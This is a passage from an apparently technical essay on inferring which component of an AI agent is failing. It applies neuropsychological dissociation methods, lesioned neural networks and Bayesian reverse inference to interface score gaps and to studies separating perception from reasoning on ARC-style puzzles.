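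t = (d − d̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)),

where d is the patient's difference, d̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the controls' differences, and n is the number of controls.

To apply the test to A, the company could use other models as controls. Suppose ten models file the reports through both interfaces, and their gaps in favor of commands average 8 points with a standard deviation of 12. For A's gap of 36, t is 2.22, just below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 20 models and the same average and spread, t would be 2.28, above the threshold of 2.09. A's gap is certainly real, but the company would need more than ten models to show that it is unusual.

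*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that a dissociation logically requires only an unusual difference between scores, and that also requiring a clear deficit makes real dissociations harder to detect. The looser criterion suits agents well because no natural line separates a healthy model from an impaired one.

The choice of controls can decide the result. *Illusions of Normality* reviews patients who seemed to have lost the names of living things but not of objects, or the reverse. In the overwhelming majority of cases, the researchers had no control data or used unsuitable controls, such as healthy people who named almost everything correctly. When controls score near the maximum, their scores hardly vary, so even a modest difference in a patient's scores looks extreme.

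Whether a gap between an agent's scores looks unusual can depend on whether the agent is compared with humans or with other models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it received only images and 0.989 when it also received text. The format made no significant difference for human players, so GPT-5's gap would be unusual in a person. But the models generally did better with text, so the gap is much weaker evidence of a problem particular to GPT-5.

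### How often opposite patterns arise by chance

If the two tasks have different units, a tester can express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the controls' average. With a large control group, the difference between these standardized scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between the tasks. The same difference is therefore more unusual when the tasks are strongly correlated. A difference of 1.5 is 2.7 standard deviations from the average difference if r is 0.84, but only 1.2 if r is 0.21.

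Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, examined how this affects double dissociations. They used the records of two large groups of patients in Rome, one tested for language problems and the other for neglect, in which a person fails to notice things on one side. By a loose definition, a patient shows a dissociation if one score is above the group's average and the other is below it. Half of all patients would meet this definition if the two tests were unrelated. With normally distributed scores, the expected share for a correlation of r is arccos(r)/π, which comes close to what Bates and colleagues found:

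| Pair of tests | Correlation | Expected share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects and naming actions | 0.84 | 18% | 13% |
| Two tests of neglect in surrounding space | 0.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Understanding and repeating sentences | 0.35 | 39% | 35% |
| Neglect of surrounding space and of one's own body | 0.21 | 43% | 43% |

Even on the two naming tests, whose scores were very highly correlated, 12 patients did better with objects and 8 did better with actions. Pairing each of the 12 with each of the 8 gives 96 apparent double dissociations. None of the 157 patients met a strict definition, which required one score at least a standard deviation above average and the other at least a standard deviation below. About nine would have met it if the tests were unrelated.

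Bates and colleagues also warn that unreliable tests create false dissociations, because measurement error lowers the correlation between them. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, which accounts for 60% of the variance in each, and the rest is noise. The tests will correlate at 0.6, and about 30% of patients will be above average on one and below average on the other. Agents' scores can be just as noisy. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy, image-only version of the token game, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

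To allow for the correlation, Bates and colleagues draw an ellipse around the typical combinations of scores and look at the patients outside it. With a correlation of 0.9, someone 0.6 standard deviations above average on one test and 0.6 below on the other falls outside the ellipse that contains 95% of patients, while someone two standard deviations above average on both falls inside. The method can therefore pick out patients whose combination of scores is unusual even though each score is ordinary. Bates and colleagues don't claim that it finds the true dissociations. They think that would require outside evidence, such as the site of the injury.

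### One general ability and two kinds of planning

Language models' scores on different tests are also strongly correlated. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed the results of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.75 between two benchmarks. By the same formula, about 23% of models, or 36 of the 156, would be above average on one of two benchmarks and below average on the other even if they had no special strength or weakness.

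Other studies also find a large general factor, but differ on its size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. The correlations may be partly due to samples that mix small, weak models with large, strong ones, much as the severity of a brain injury affects all of a patient's scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in a set of frontier models.

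Models can have separate abilities and still show a strong general factor, because those abilities can improve together if developers train larger models on more of everything. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities within planning. They tested 11 open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 problems of eight kinds. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked in a harness where they could keep notes in files.

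In the simplest explanation of the results, each model has one planning ability θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The explanation that Huang and colleagues prefer has two abilities, and each problem has a difficulty on both:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part of a problem and 20% on the other has an 18% chance overall, and perfecting the stronger part would raise this only to 20%.

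Two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters favored the explanation with two abilities. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fitting, compared with 84.7% for the explanation with one ability. Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible now and what it will change. The second is structural enumeration, which covers what can ever be reached from the current state and what must happen on the way to a goal. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration.

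They also tried a version in which the abilities add up, so that one can compensate for the other, and it fit little better than one with a single ability. They take this as evidence that the abilities can't substitute for each other. But their formula gives the abilities equal weight for every problem, so the sum works just like a single ability and had almost no chance of fitting better. A fairer test would let problems rely on the two abilities to different degrees.

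An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the two-ability account more directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable states, so it didn't have to work them out. Its score on questions about what can be reached rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Over all the problems, its estimated structural ability rose, but its estimated operational ability did not clearly change. A list of the same length that supported wrong answers lowered the score, and irrelevant text made no difference, so the content of the list mattered.

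The individual tasks don't all fit this division. Questions about what must happen on the way to a goal also belong to structural enumeration, but the complete list barely changed their score, which was 52.3% with the list and 53.8% without it. A general memory aid raised the score to 65.4%, a larger gain than it gave on any of the three operational tasks in the comparison.

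## Inferring the failing component from the pattern

Suppose model A's gap of 36 reports has passed every check so far. The two interfaces present the same task, a higher step limit doesn't close the gap, and few other models have one as large. Model B's gap in the other direction has passed the checks too. An engineer proposes that A's perception is faulty, meaning that A loses details when it converts screenshots into tokens. This would explain A's scores, but other faults might explain them too. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about how to choose among such explanations.

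### Dissociations without separate modules

One of the simplest counterexamples is Shallice's pair of patients with blind spots in different places, because the cells that serve those places belong to one continuous map. Bullinaria suggests that word meanings could form a similar map in the brain. An injury to one region might then remove the names of animals but spare those of tools, even though neither category has its own module.

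Agent A might read text in the middle of a screenshot well and text near the edges badly, while agent B does the opposite. Both patterns could still come from a continuous map of the screen. To check, a tester can place the same text at many points between the middle and the edges. If reading depends on a continuous map, accuracy should change gradually across the screen. A sharp break at some boundary would be better evidence of two separate parts.

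Allergies provide another counterexample. People digest peanuts and prawns with the same system, apart from some subtle chemistry, yet some people can't eat peanuts and others can't eat prawns. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater imagines someone who knows no anatomy and who concludes from this pattern that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

The allergies do show that something differs between digesting prawns and digesting peanuts. Davies points out that two tasks can share most of their modules but each have one of its own, and that separately damaging those two modules would produce a double dissociation. The example is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that the separate parts are large.

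Chater's example of two athletes is harder to answer. One gets blisters from throwing the javelin and the other from putting the shot, and each can still do the other's event. Both events use the whole hand, but they press on different parts of it. (This is the kind of unequal demand on shared parts that reproduced A's and B's scores earlier.)

#### Backup strategies

A double dissociation can arise even if two tasks use the same parts to the same degree. Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People normally stand and use their right hand for both. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well with it. Someone who injures a leg can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The dissociation arises because the two tasks allow different backup strategies.

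Models A and B could differ in the same way. Suppose A often forgets which reports it has already filed. Through commands, it can print a list of them whenever it loses its place, but on the screen the same list is several clicks away, so A rarely opens it. Suppose B has trouble remembering the exact names of the budget categories. The screen offers a menu of them, but through commands B has to look them up in the documentation, and it often guesses instead. A would then do worse through the screen and B through commands, although neither has trouble seeing the screen or writing commands.

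Chater's example works only if the observer cannot see the people's bodies, because anyone watching would notice the fruit picker switch hands. A tester can usually see what an agent does, since the harness can record every action. If A's command runs are full of requests for the list of saved reports, the tester can disable that command and see whether the score of 82 falls.

### What researchers found by damaging networks

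Researchers have also tested the inference on artificial neural networks, especially in the 1990s. They could damage a network as they liked and compare the resulting pattern of errors with a structure they already knew. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with 8 inputs, 8 outputs and 16 hidden units between them to copy a string of eight ones and zeros. But if the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three, so 11110110 became 11110001. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions.

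A single network learned both tasks, but different kinds of damage affected them differently:

| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

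The last two rows form a double dissociation. But Shallice had objected to earlier demonstrations because a single unit in such a small network can matter as much as a whole module. Bullinaria and Chater accept that the objection applies to their own demonstration. Bullinaria reports that when they made the networks larger, with enough hidden units the double dissociations turned into single ones, in which performance on the exceptions always declined first.

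Bullinaria explains the change by looking at how much each hidden unit contributes to an output. If cⱼ is the contribution of unit j, its share of the total is

C = cⱼ / Σₖ cₖ.

A hidden unit's contribution to an output can be positive or negative, so a single contribution can exceed the total. This was common in a network with 30 hidden units, where removing one unit could change the answer completely. It was rare in a network with 100, where damage weakened all the outputs gradually and the network first lost what it had learned least securely. Exceptions are learned less securely because training on the rule pulls the weights the other way.

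Large networks can still have this problem. Bullinaria later obtained a double dissociation with a crossover in a network with 100 hidden units by showing it the exceptions about 30 times as often as the regular items. This required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, as well as particular kinds and amounts of damage. Bullinaria concludes that such a balance can occur naturally. In language, for example, irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often, and Bullinaria expects that evolution has produced similar balances in other areas. Something similar may happen in agents if their developers train them heavily on a few interfaces with unusual rules.

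#### Random damage

Double dissociations can also be rare accidents. Davies describes an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained one network to form plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs was nearly intact while performance on irregular verbs had fallen by at least half. One copy showed the reverse. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, an earlier paper on such networks, describes apparent double dissociations as the expected tails of a bell curve.

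The chance that two randomly chosen copies would form the double dissociation is

2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720),

or about 1.3 in a million. This matters because neuropsychologists publish striking cases, not random ones. Someone who searches thousands of patients, or thousands of combinations of models and tasks, may find a pair like this without any separate modules behind it. The imbalance between 126 and 1 is also a clue. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single-route account predicts that one direction will be more common, whereas a modular account does not commit itself either way.

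#### Concrete and abstract words

David Plaut's 1995 network is a stronger challenge, because its double dissociation between abstract and concrete words came from damage to two pathways that both kinds of word used. Some patients with reading disorders have more trouble with abstract words, such as "truth", and others with concrete ones, such as "table". Bullinaria cites one patient, PW, who read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, and another, CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

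The network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and then the meanings to sounds. It represented meanings with 98 features, and concrete words had more features than abstract words. A direct pathway from spelling produced a rough version of the meaning, which a loop of "clean-up" units then refined. Concrete words benefited more from the loop because their features supported one another, while abstract words depended more on the direct pathway.

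According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from spelling to the first hidden layer severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that standard neuropsychological reasoning would have led researchers to infer separate modules for the two kinds of word, which the network did not have.

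Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is largely about the word "module", and would prefer that researchers stop using it. The two damaged places had different functions, so the double dissociation indicated a real division in the network, but it would have been a mistake to name the parts after the tasks.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, checked such inferences by looking inside their networks. One network with nine hidden units learned to handle four types of logical argument. Removing one unit caused 192 errors, all on arguments of the form "not both", and removing another caused 192 errors, all on arguments that begin with "if". These errors alone would suggest that each unit served one form of argument, but in the intact network the second unit responded to both forms. The inference from the double dissociation was therefore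 correct that there was some specialization but wrong about what the second unit did.

### Glymour's problem of discovery

These examples show that the inference can go wrong. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asked whether any method could reliably get it right. He represented each possible mind as a graph in which information travels from inputs through modules to outputs. Researchers see only which abilities each patient has kept, and from this they have to work out the graph that all healthy people share.

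Glymour set a lenient standard, under which a method succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right graph, even if the researchers never know that it has. He initially assumed that damage is all or nothing, that a patient loses an ability if any part of the path for that ability is missing, and that every possible combination of injuries will turn up sooner or later.

Suppose an agent can receive a receipt as an image or as text, and can file the report by clicking or by typing a command. This gives it four abilities, one for each pairing of input and output. If all four pass through one central module, removing that module destroys all of them, and removing either the image input or the click output destroys two. In this graph, no injury can destroy only the ability to go from an image to a click, so a tester who finds an agent with exactly that loss can reject the graph. Researchers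 can solve many problems of this kind by collecting such cases.

The method fails if damage can be partial. Suppose that going from an image to a click demands more of the central module than the other three abilities do. Slight damage to that module could then destroy only this ability, so the tester could no longer reject the graph. Glymour concludes that identifying modules from patterns of deficits is "hopeless" without strong prior knowledge of how demanding each ability is.

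Jeffrey Bub replied to Glymour in the same year. As *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* explains, Bub showed that the problem becomes solvable with two more assumptions. The first is that two graphs count as the same if they differ only in whether a module is drawn as one piece or as several smaller ones. The second is that a single quantity describes each module's condition, and that every task using the module gets worse as that quantity falls. Under the first assumption, researchers can't find out what some modules consist of. The second may be too simple for a language model, since a part that handles images could lose the ability to read small print but still recognize large shapes, or the reverse.

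Glymour still saw a point in neuropsychology, and thought researchers should concentrate on showing how demanding different tasks are. This is easier with agents than with patients, because testers can measure and limit the tokens and steps a task takes. Even so, the graph inside the model remains unknown.

### Davies's reply

Davies answers more generally that the step from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. Researchers list the explanations they can think of and choose the one that best accounts for all the evidence. A doctor reasons this way when choosing the most likely cause of a fever, even though the fever doesn't logically imply that cause. On this view, the damaged networks are counterexamples only to a rule that a double dissociation always implies separate modules, and Davies finds little sign that neuropsychologists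 ever relied on such a rule.

Glymour's demand for a method that always finds the right architecture is also too strong for Davies. It is enough if the data shift the balance of support between theories. For a theory T₂ with two routes, a theory T₁ with one, and a double dissociation D, Bayes' rule gives the shift as

P(T₂|D) / P(T₁|D) = [P(D|T₂) / P(D|T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)].

The last ratio compares how probable the two theories were before the double dissociation was observed, and the middle ratio compares how probable the double dissociation is on each theory. Suppose that it is ten times as probable on the two-route theory, but other evidence had already made the one-route theory 50 times as probable as its rival. The double dissociation then reduces the odds in favor of the one-route theory from 50 to 1 to 5 to 1, so that theory is still the more probable of the two.

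Davies illustrates the process with theories of reading aloud. Some patients can read regular words and invented ones, such as "slint", but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Others can read real words, including irregular ones, but not invented ones. For years, the obvious explanation was that people have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules about letters and sounds. The rival idea was a single route, but nobody had explained in detail how it would work. Then Seidenberg and McClelland trained one network on 2,897 words, and it read more than 97% of them correctly, including irregular ones. It was worse than people at reading invented words, but later networks did about as well as people.

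Once both sides had working models, they had to compete on other evidence. Supporters of the networks came to attribute the trouble with "pint" to damage to another route, which goes through word meanings. Their critics pointed to patients who had lost word meanings but still read irregular words normally. The supporters answered that patients differ in how much they relied on meaning before their injury, which the critics dismissed as circular. Every theory still had to account for the double dissociation, but this evidence could not settle the dispute.

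This is a good defense of neuropsychology as a whole, but it is less useful to someone with two scores from one agent. An inference to the best explanation is only as good as the set of explanations considered. An engineer who considers only "faulty perception" will choose it for lack of alternatives. Chater and Davies agree that each case needs to be judged in light of other evidence, and Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it.

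### Reverse inference

The engineer's argument about A resembles one that is common in brain imaging. Studies of a mental process, such as language, often find activity in a certain area of the brain. When a new task activates that area, researchers conclude that the task involves the same process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference, because researchers reason backward from an observed pattern to the process that produced it. As a deduction, it commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

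Poldrack therefore treats it as a question of probability. Let X be the process and Z the observed pattern. Bayes' rule gives

P(X|Z) = P(Z|X)P(X) / [P(Z|X)P(X) + P(Z|not X)P(not X)].

P(X) is the prior, the probability of X before anyone sees the pattern. P(Z|X) and P(Z|not X) are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the pattern with and without X. The conclusion is strong only if the pattern is much more probable with X than without it.

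To see how strong such inferences are in practice, Poldrack searched a database of imaging results for activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in language:

| | Active | Not active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 19.1% |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 8.5% |

Activity in Broca's area is about 2.3 times as likely during a language task as during another task. This ratio is the Bayes factor. If the initial probability that a task involves language is 0.5, observing this activity raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

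A narrower observation can be more informative. The Bayes factor of 2.3 came from a cube 20 millimeters wide. It rose to 4.5 with a 4-millimeter cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40-millimeter cube. The overall gap between an agent's two scores is like the large cube, because many different faults could produce it. Fewer faults could produce a particular kind of error. If A keeps entering 8.80 where the receipt has 3.80, a fault in reading is much more likely than a fault in clicking or planning.

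Poldrack points out that reverse inference from behavior has the same limits, so the formula applies to agents too. He recommends finding more selective evidence or raising the prior, for instance by choosing tasks already known to involve the process. Poldrack (2008) later gave the method a qualified defense. Researchers in this field want explanations more than deductive laws, so even weak evidence can help them, especially in deciding what to test next.

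#### The calculation for model A

Suppose that the engineer's experience with similar agents gives a prior of 0.4 that A's perception is faulty. If it is, a large gap between the screen and commands is very likely, say 0.9. But the gap would be fairly likely even if A's perception were fine, say 0.6, because clicking in the wrong place or forgetting earlier screenshots would also lower the screen score. The probability that A's perception is faulty is then

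(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

The gap of 36 reports is certainly real, but it has raised the probability only from 0.4 to 0.5. More runs through the same two interfaces would hardly help, because they would measure the gap more precisely without making it more selective.

A different interface would help more. The company adds a third one that still shows A the screenshot but puts a number on each button and field, so that A can choose an element by number instead of giving coordinates. Suppose that A still does much worse than it does through commands. The engineer judges this result to have a probability of 0.8 if perception is faulty and 0.2 if it isn't. Starting from 0.5, the new probability is

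(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If the gap had disappeared, the same likelihoods would have lowered the probability to 0.2. The test was worth running because either result would have changed the engineer's mind.

The figure of 0.2 combines several rival explanations, and it helps to separate them. Suppose that before the test the engineer gave clicking a probability of 0.4 and memory a probability of 0.1:

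| Fault | Before the test | Chance that the gap remains | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Clicking | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Memory | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The test with the third interface almost rules out clicking as the failing component. It doesn't separate perception from memory, because A still has to remember a long series of screenshots. Perception is still five times as probable as memory.

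All these numbers are judgments, and different ones would change the result. An engineer who started with a prior of 0.1 would end at 0.4 after the same two observations. Poldrack could count past studies, but testers of agents have few such records. They can estimate likelihoods by deliberately breaking a known part and recording what happens. Even rough numbers are useful, because to choose them the engineer has to ask how probable the gap would be if perception were fine.

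### Removing one suspected demand at a time

It is often easier to start with the rival explanations and look for a test for which they predict different results. Henson (2006) calls a version of this forward inference. Researchers look for qualitatively different patterns of brain activity that can distinguish between competing theories, rather than trying to infer a process from a given pattern.

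*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the wording of a task. It uses a method called SCALPEL to find out why language models failed a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. In the usual version of the test, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which food she loves. The answer is jam, because she can't see inside. In the altered version, the container is transparent, so the answer is ice cream. Models from 2023 that did well on the usual version mostly still answered "jam".

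The models may have failed because they had only learned to match familiar stories, or because they had missed a step, such as recognizing that a person can see into a transparent container. Pi and colleagues wrote versions of the stories that each spelled out one possible missing step, then ran GPT-4 20 times on each of 14 stories. With two answers to choose from, guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the story | GPT-4 correct |
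|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 36% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, mentioning that Anna looked helped somewhat, and adding that she recognized the contents solved most of the problem. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed mainly because it did not infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize its contents. The successful version was no closer than the others to the familiar story, which counts against the idea that GPT-4 was only matching stories.

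The last change also made the story longer and mentioned Anna's state of mind, either of which might have helped, so Pi and colleagues wrote two controls. In one, Anna "recognizes what it says", which refers to the label and differs only slightly from the successful version. GPT-4 scored 27%. In the other, she "visualizes what is inside", which mentions a mental state without saying that she recognized anything. GPT-4 scored 56%, gaining about half of the full improvement. Directing attention to Anna's mind or to the contents seems to have helped, in addition to supplying the missing step.

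The evidence about transparency is weaker than it looks, because a model that misses two steps in a row will not score higher when given only the first. The successful version doesn't settle the matter either, since a reader told that Anna recognizes the contents no longer needs to know that the container is transparent. A better test would state both that anyone can see inside and that Anna looks at the container. GPT-3.5, an older model, scored only 54% on the version that nearly solved the problem for GPT-4, so it was probably missing other steps as well.

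Pi and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a side demand that hides the ability to reason about beliefs. But they also say that a robust grasp of other minds should include knowing that people recognize what they see. On that view, the added sentence supplied some of the understanding that the test was meant to measure.

For model A, the company can treat the three suspected faults in the same way. Each needs a variant that removes one demand and a control that makes a similar change without removing it:

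| Suspected fault | Variant | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading small print | Enlarge the receipts | Enlarge the menus by the same amount |
| Clicking in the right place | Accept element numbers | Show the numbers but still require coordinates |
| Remembering earlier reports | Add a list of the reports already filed | Add a list of the same length about another account |

After the test with element numbers, memory is the second most likely cause, behind perception, so the company should try the list next. Suppose the list makes no difference, and the engineer gives this result a probability of 0.1 if memory is at fault and 0.9 if either of the others is. The probability that perception is faulty then rises from 0.80 to about 0.93. If enlarging the receipts also raises A's score and enlarging the menus does not, the fault very likely lies in reading the receipts, though it could still be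 in either the harness or the model.

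## Case: seeing or reasoning in visual puzzles

Researchers disagree about whether models fail grid puzzles because they misread the grids or because they can't work out the rule behind them. The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 as a test of general reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the position of a yellow cell near the corner determines how far a green shape rotates. People find such puzzles easy, but models did badly on them for years, which led many to conclude that models reason poorly.

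The blogger anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, questioned this conclusion just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each color. anokas doubled every row and column, which quadrupled the grid's size but left the rule much the same. Of 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved on its first try, it solved only 8 when they were enlarged. People's success did not depend on grid size. But the larger puzzles also required longer answers, so o1-mini may have understood some of them and made mistakes writing out the answer.

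### Describing first and reasoning second

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two abilities in models that accept images. In an ordinary run, the model receives all the images of a puzzle at once. In a two-stage run, a model g first describes each image in words without seeing the others. A model h then solves the puzzle from the images and their descriptions together:

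(x₁, g(x₁), y₁, g(y₁)), …, (xₙ, g(xₙ), yₙ, g(yₙ)), (xₙ₊₁, g(xₙ₊₁)).

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two grids of pair i, and xₙ₊₁ is the new grid. Because g receives only one image at a time, it cannot find the rule by comparing grids and then include it in a description.

The study used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and simpler rules. In ACRE, the model sees which objects make a board light up and has to predict what other combinations will do. In Bongard-LOGO, it sees drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, then has to sort new drawings into the two groups, so guessing would score 50%.

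Wang and colleagues first used the same model for both stages, then gave the describing to a stronger model:

| Puzzles (weaker and stronger model) | Weaker alone | Weaker describes and reasons | Stronger describes, weaker reasons | Stronger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, o1) | 8.1% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.1% | 20.1% | 32.9% | 34.2% |
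| Bongard-LOGO (GPT-4o, o1) | 62.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o) | 22.0% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |

Giving a model its own descriptions of the puzzles raised its score by 11 to 12.5 points. A stronger model's descriptions raised it further, and in three of the four rows the score nearly matched or exceeded the stronger model's own. LLaVA-1.5, an old open model, could evidently solve most ACRE puzzles once GPT-4o had described them, which rules out the explanation that its reasoning was too weak for those puzzles in any form.

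The exception is o1 on Mini-ARC, where it stayed 20.5 points ahead of GPT-4o even when GPT-4o had o1's descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that o1 may have seen Mini-ARC in training, since it beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Mini-ARC but loses to it on ARC. Alternatively, o1 may reason better about these puzzles, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

A bigger gap in the design is that Wang and colleagues never tested a strong model on a weak model's descriptions. If o1 had scored 45% on Mini-ARC with GPT-4o's descriptions, for example, better reasoning would have helped more than better descriptions did. The stronger model in the last column also worked without descriptions. It might have gained from its own descriptions, as the weaker models did, and pulled ahead again.

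#### Sorting the errors

Wang and colleagues also read samples of the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. The steps were perceiving the examples, finding the rule, perceiving the new grid and applying the rule. This table combines the two perception steps and the two reasoning steps, with the count before and after the model received its own descriptions:

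| Sample | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, 50 tasks | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 | 6 → 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 tasks | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 | 62 → 73 |
| ACRE, 50 tasks | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 | 12 → 18 |

Perception errors made up more than 80% of the failures in ordinary runs. But attributing each failure to its first mistake biases the count toward perception errors, because when a model misreads a grid, the run doesn't test its reasoning on the correct input. On Bongard-LOGO, descriptions removed 19 perception errors but produced only 11 more correct answers, and reasoning errors then accounted for over half of the remaining failures. When GPT-4o described the ACRE images for LLaVA, all nine remaining errors in the sample were failures to find the rule.

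The labels are also debatable. Wang and colleagues illustrate perception errors with a model's statement that the cells with the value 3 kept their original positions in one example, when they had moved. The model may have misread the second grid, or it may have guessed the wrong rule and described the grid to fit.

### What a description adds

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from descriptions entirely to better perception. They checked one rival explanation, that the reasoning model benefited from more input or from combining words with pictures. On Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o scored 62% with images, 70% with descriptions alone and 73% with both. On ACRE, LLaVA scored 22%, 32% and 34.5% in the same three conditions. Descriptions alone therefore produced most of the gain, at least on these two datasets.

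The words may still help for reasons other than perception. For example, language models have had far more practice reasoning about text, so they might do better with a description even if they had read the picture perfectly. Text doesn't always help, though. *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) asked models whether two knots had the same standard code. Claude was right about 90% of the time when given drawings of the knots, but did no better than chance when given the codes as text.

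The describing model may also do part of the reasoning. The Mini-ARC prompt told it that its observations would help other models discover the rule, and asked for objects, their shapes and "any additional patterns". In the sample description, the model notes a diagonal arrangement and suggests that one color's two locations may mean "grouping or repetition". In Bongard-LOGO, a single drawing can show the whole concept. If the describing model names that concept in every positive example, the reasoning model only has to notice the repeated word.

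Wang and colleagues deliberately include objects because they regard seeing objects as part of human perception. But Chollet designed ARC around basic knowledge that includes the idea of an object. Whether grouping cells into the right objects counts as seeing or reasoning is partly a matter of definition, and it counts as seeing in the two-stage study.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) scored descriptions of grids from the interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3 against an answer key written in advance. A fully accurate description of the cells and connected shapes earned 3 of 28 points. Adding guesses about each object's role raised the score to 20, and adding calculated relations, such as which areas are enclosed, raised it to 25. These points measure how useful the descriptions were, not how many games the agent won, but they show that an accurate description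 may contain little of what a player needs to know.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tried to keep such help out. For 209 puzzles about everyday objects, people checked reference descriptions to make sure that they covered the picture without revealing the rule or favoring an answer. Each model then described a puzzle and answered it in one response, and GPT-5.2 judged the description against the reference. If D is a correct description and A a correct answer,

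P(A) = P(D) × P(A|D) + P(not D) × P(A|not D).

A model whose only problem was perception would have P(A|D) near 1. The strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still missed about 9–12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. Some of these failures may be misreadings that the judge overlooked, since it disagreed with human judges on 7.2% of the descriptions. Giving the models the reference descriptions raised their scores but did not remove all the errors. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this gain could come from corrected facts, the ease of working with text, or both.

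### Finding a rule and carrying it out

Perception can fail when a model looks for the rule or when it applies the rule, and the two failures may have different causes. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, began with a task that needed no rule at all. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a grid from each of five ARC puzzles, in several text and image formats, and asked it to describe what was there. If a feature occupies the cells F and the model reports the cells F′, its error is

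|(F \ F′) ∪ (F′ \ F)| / |F|,

the number of missed and invented cells divided by the feature's true size. Reporting a single dot as a two-by-two square that includes it gives an error of 3. The score is 100 minus the errors, weighted by how important each feature is to the puzzle.

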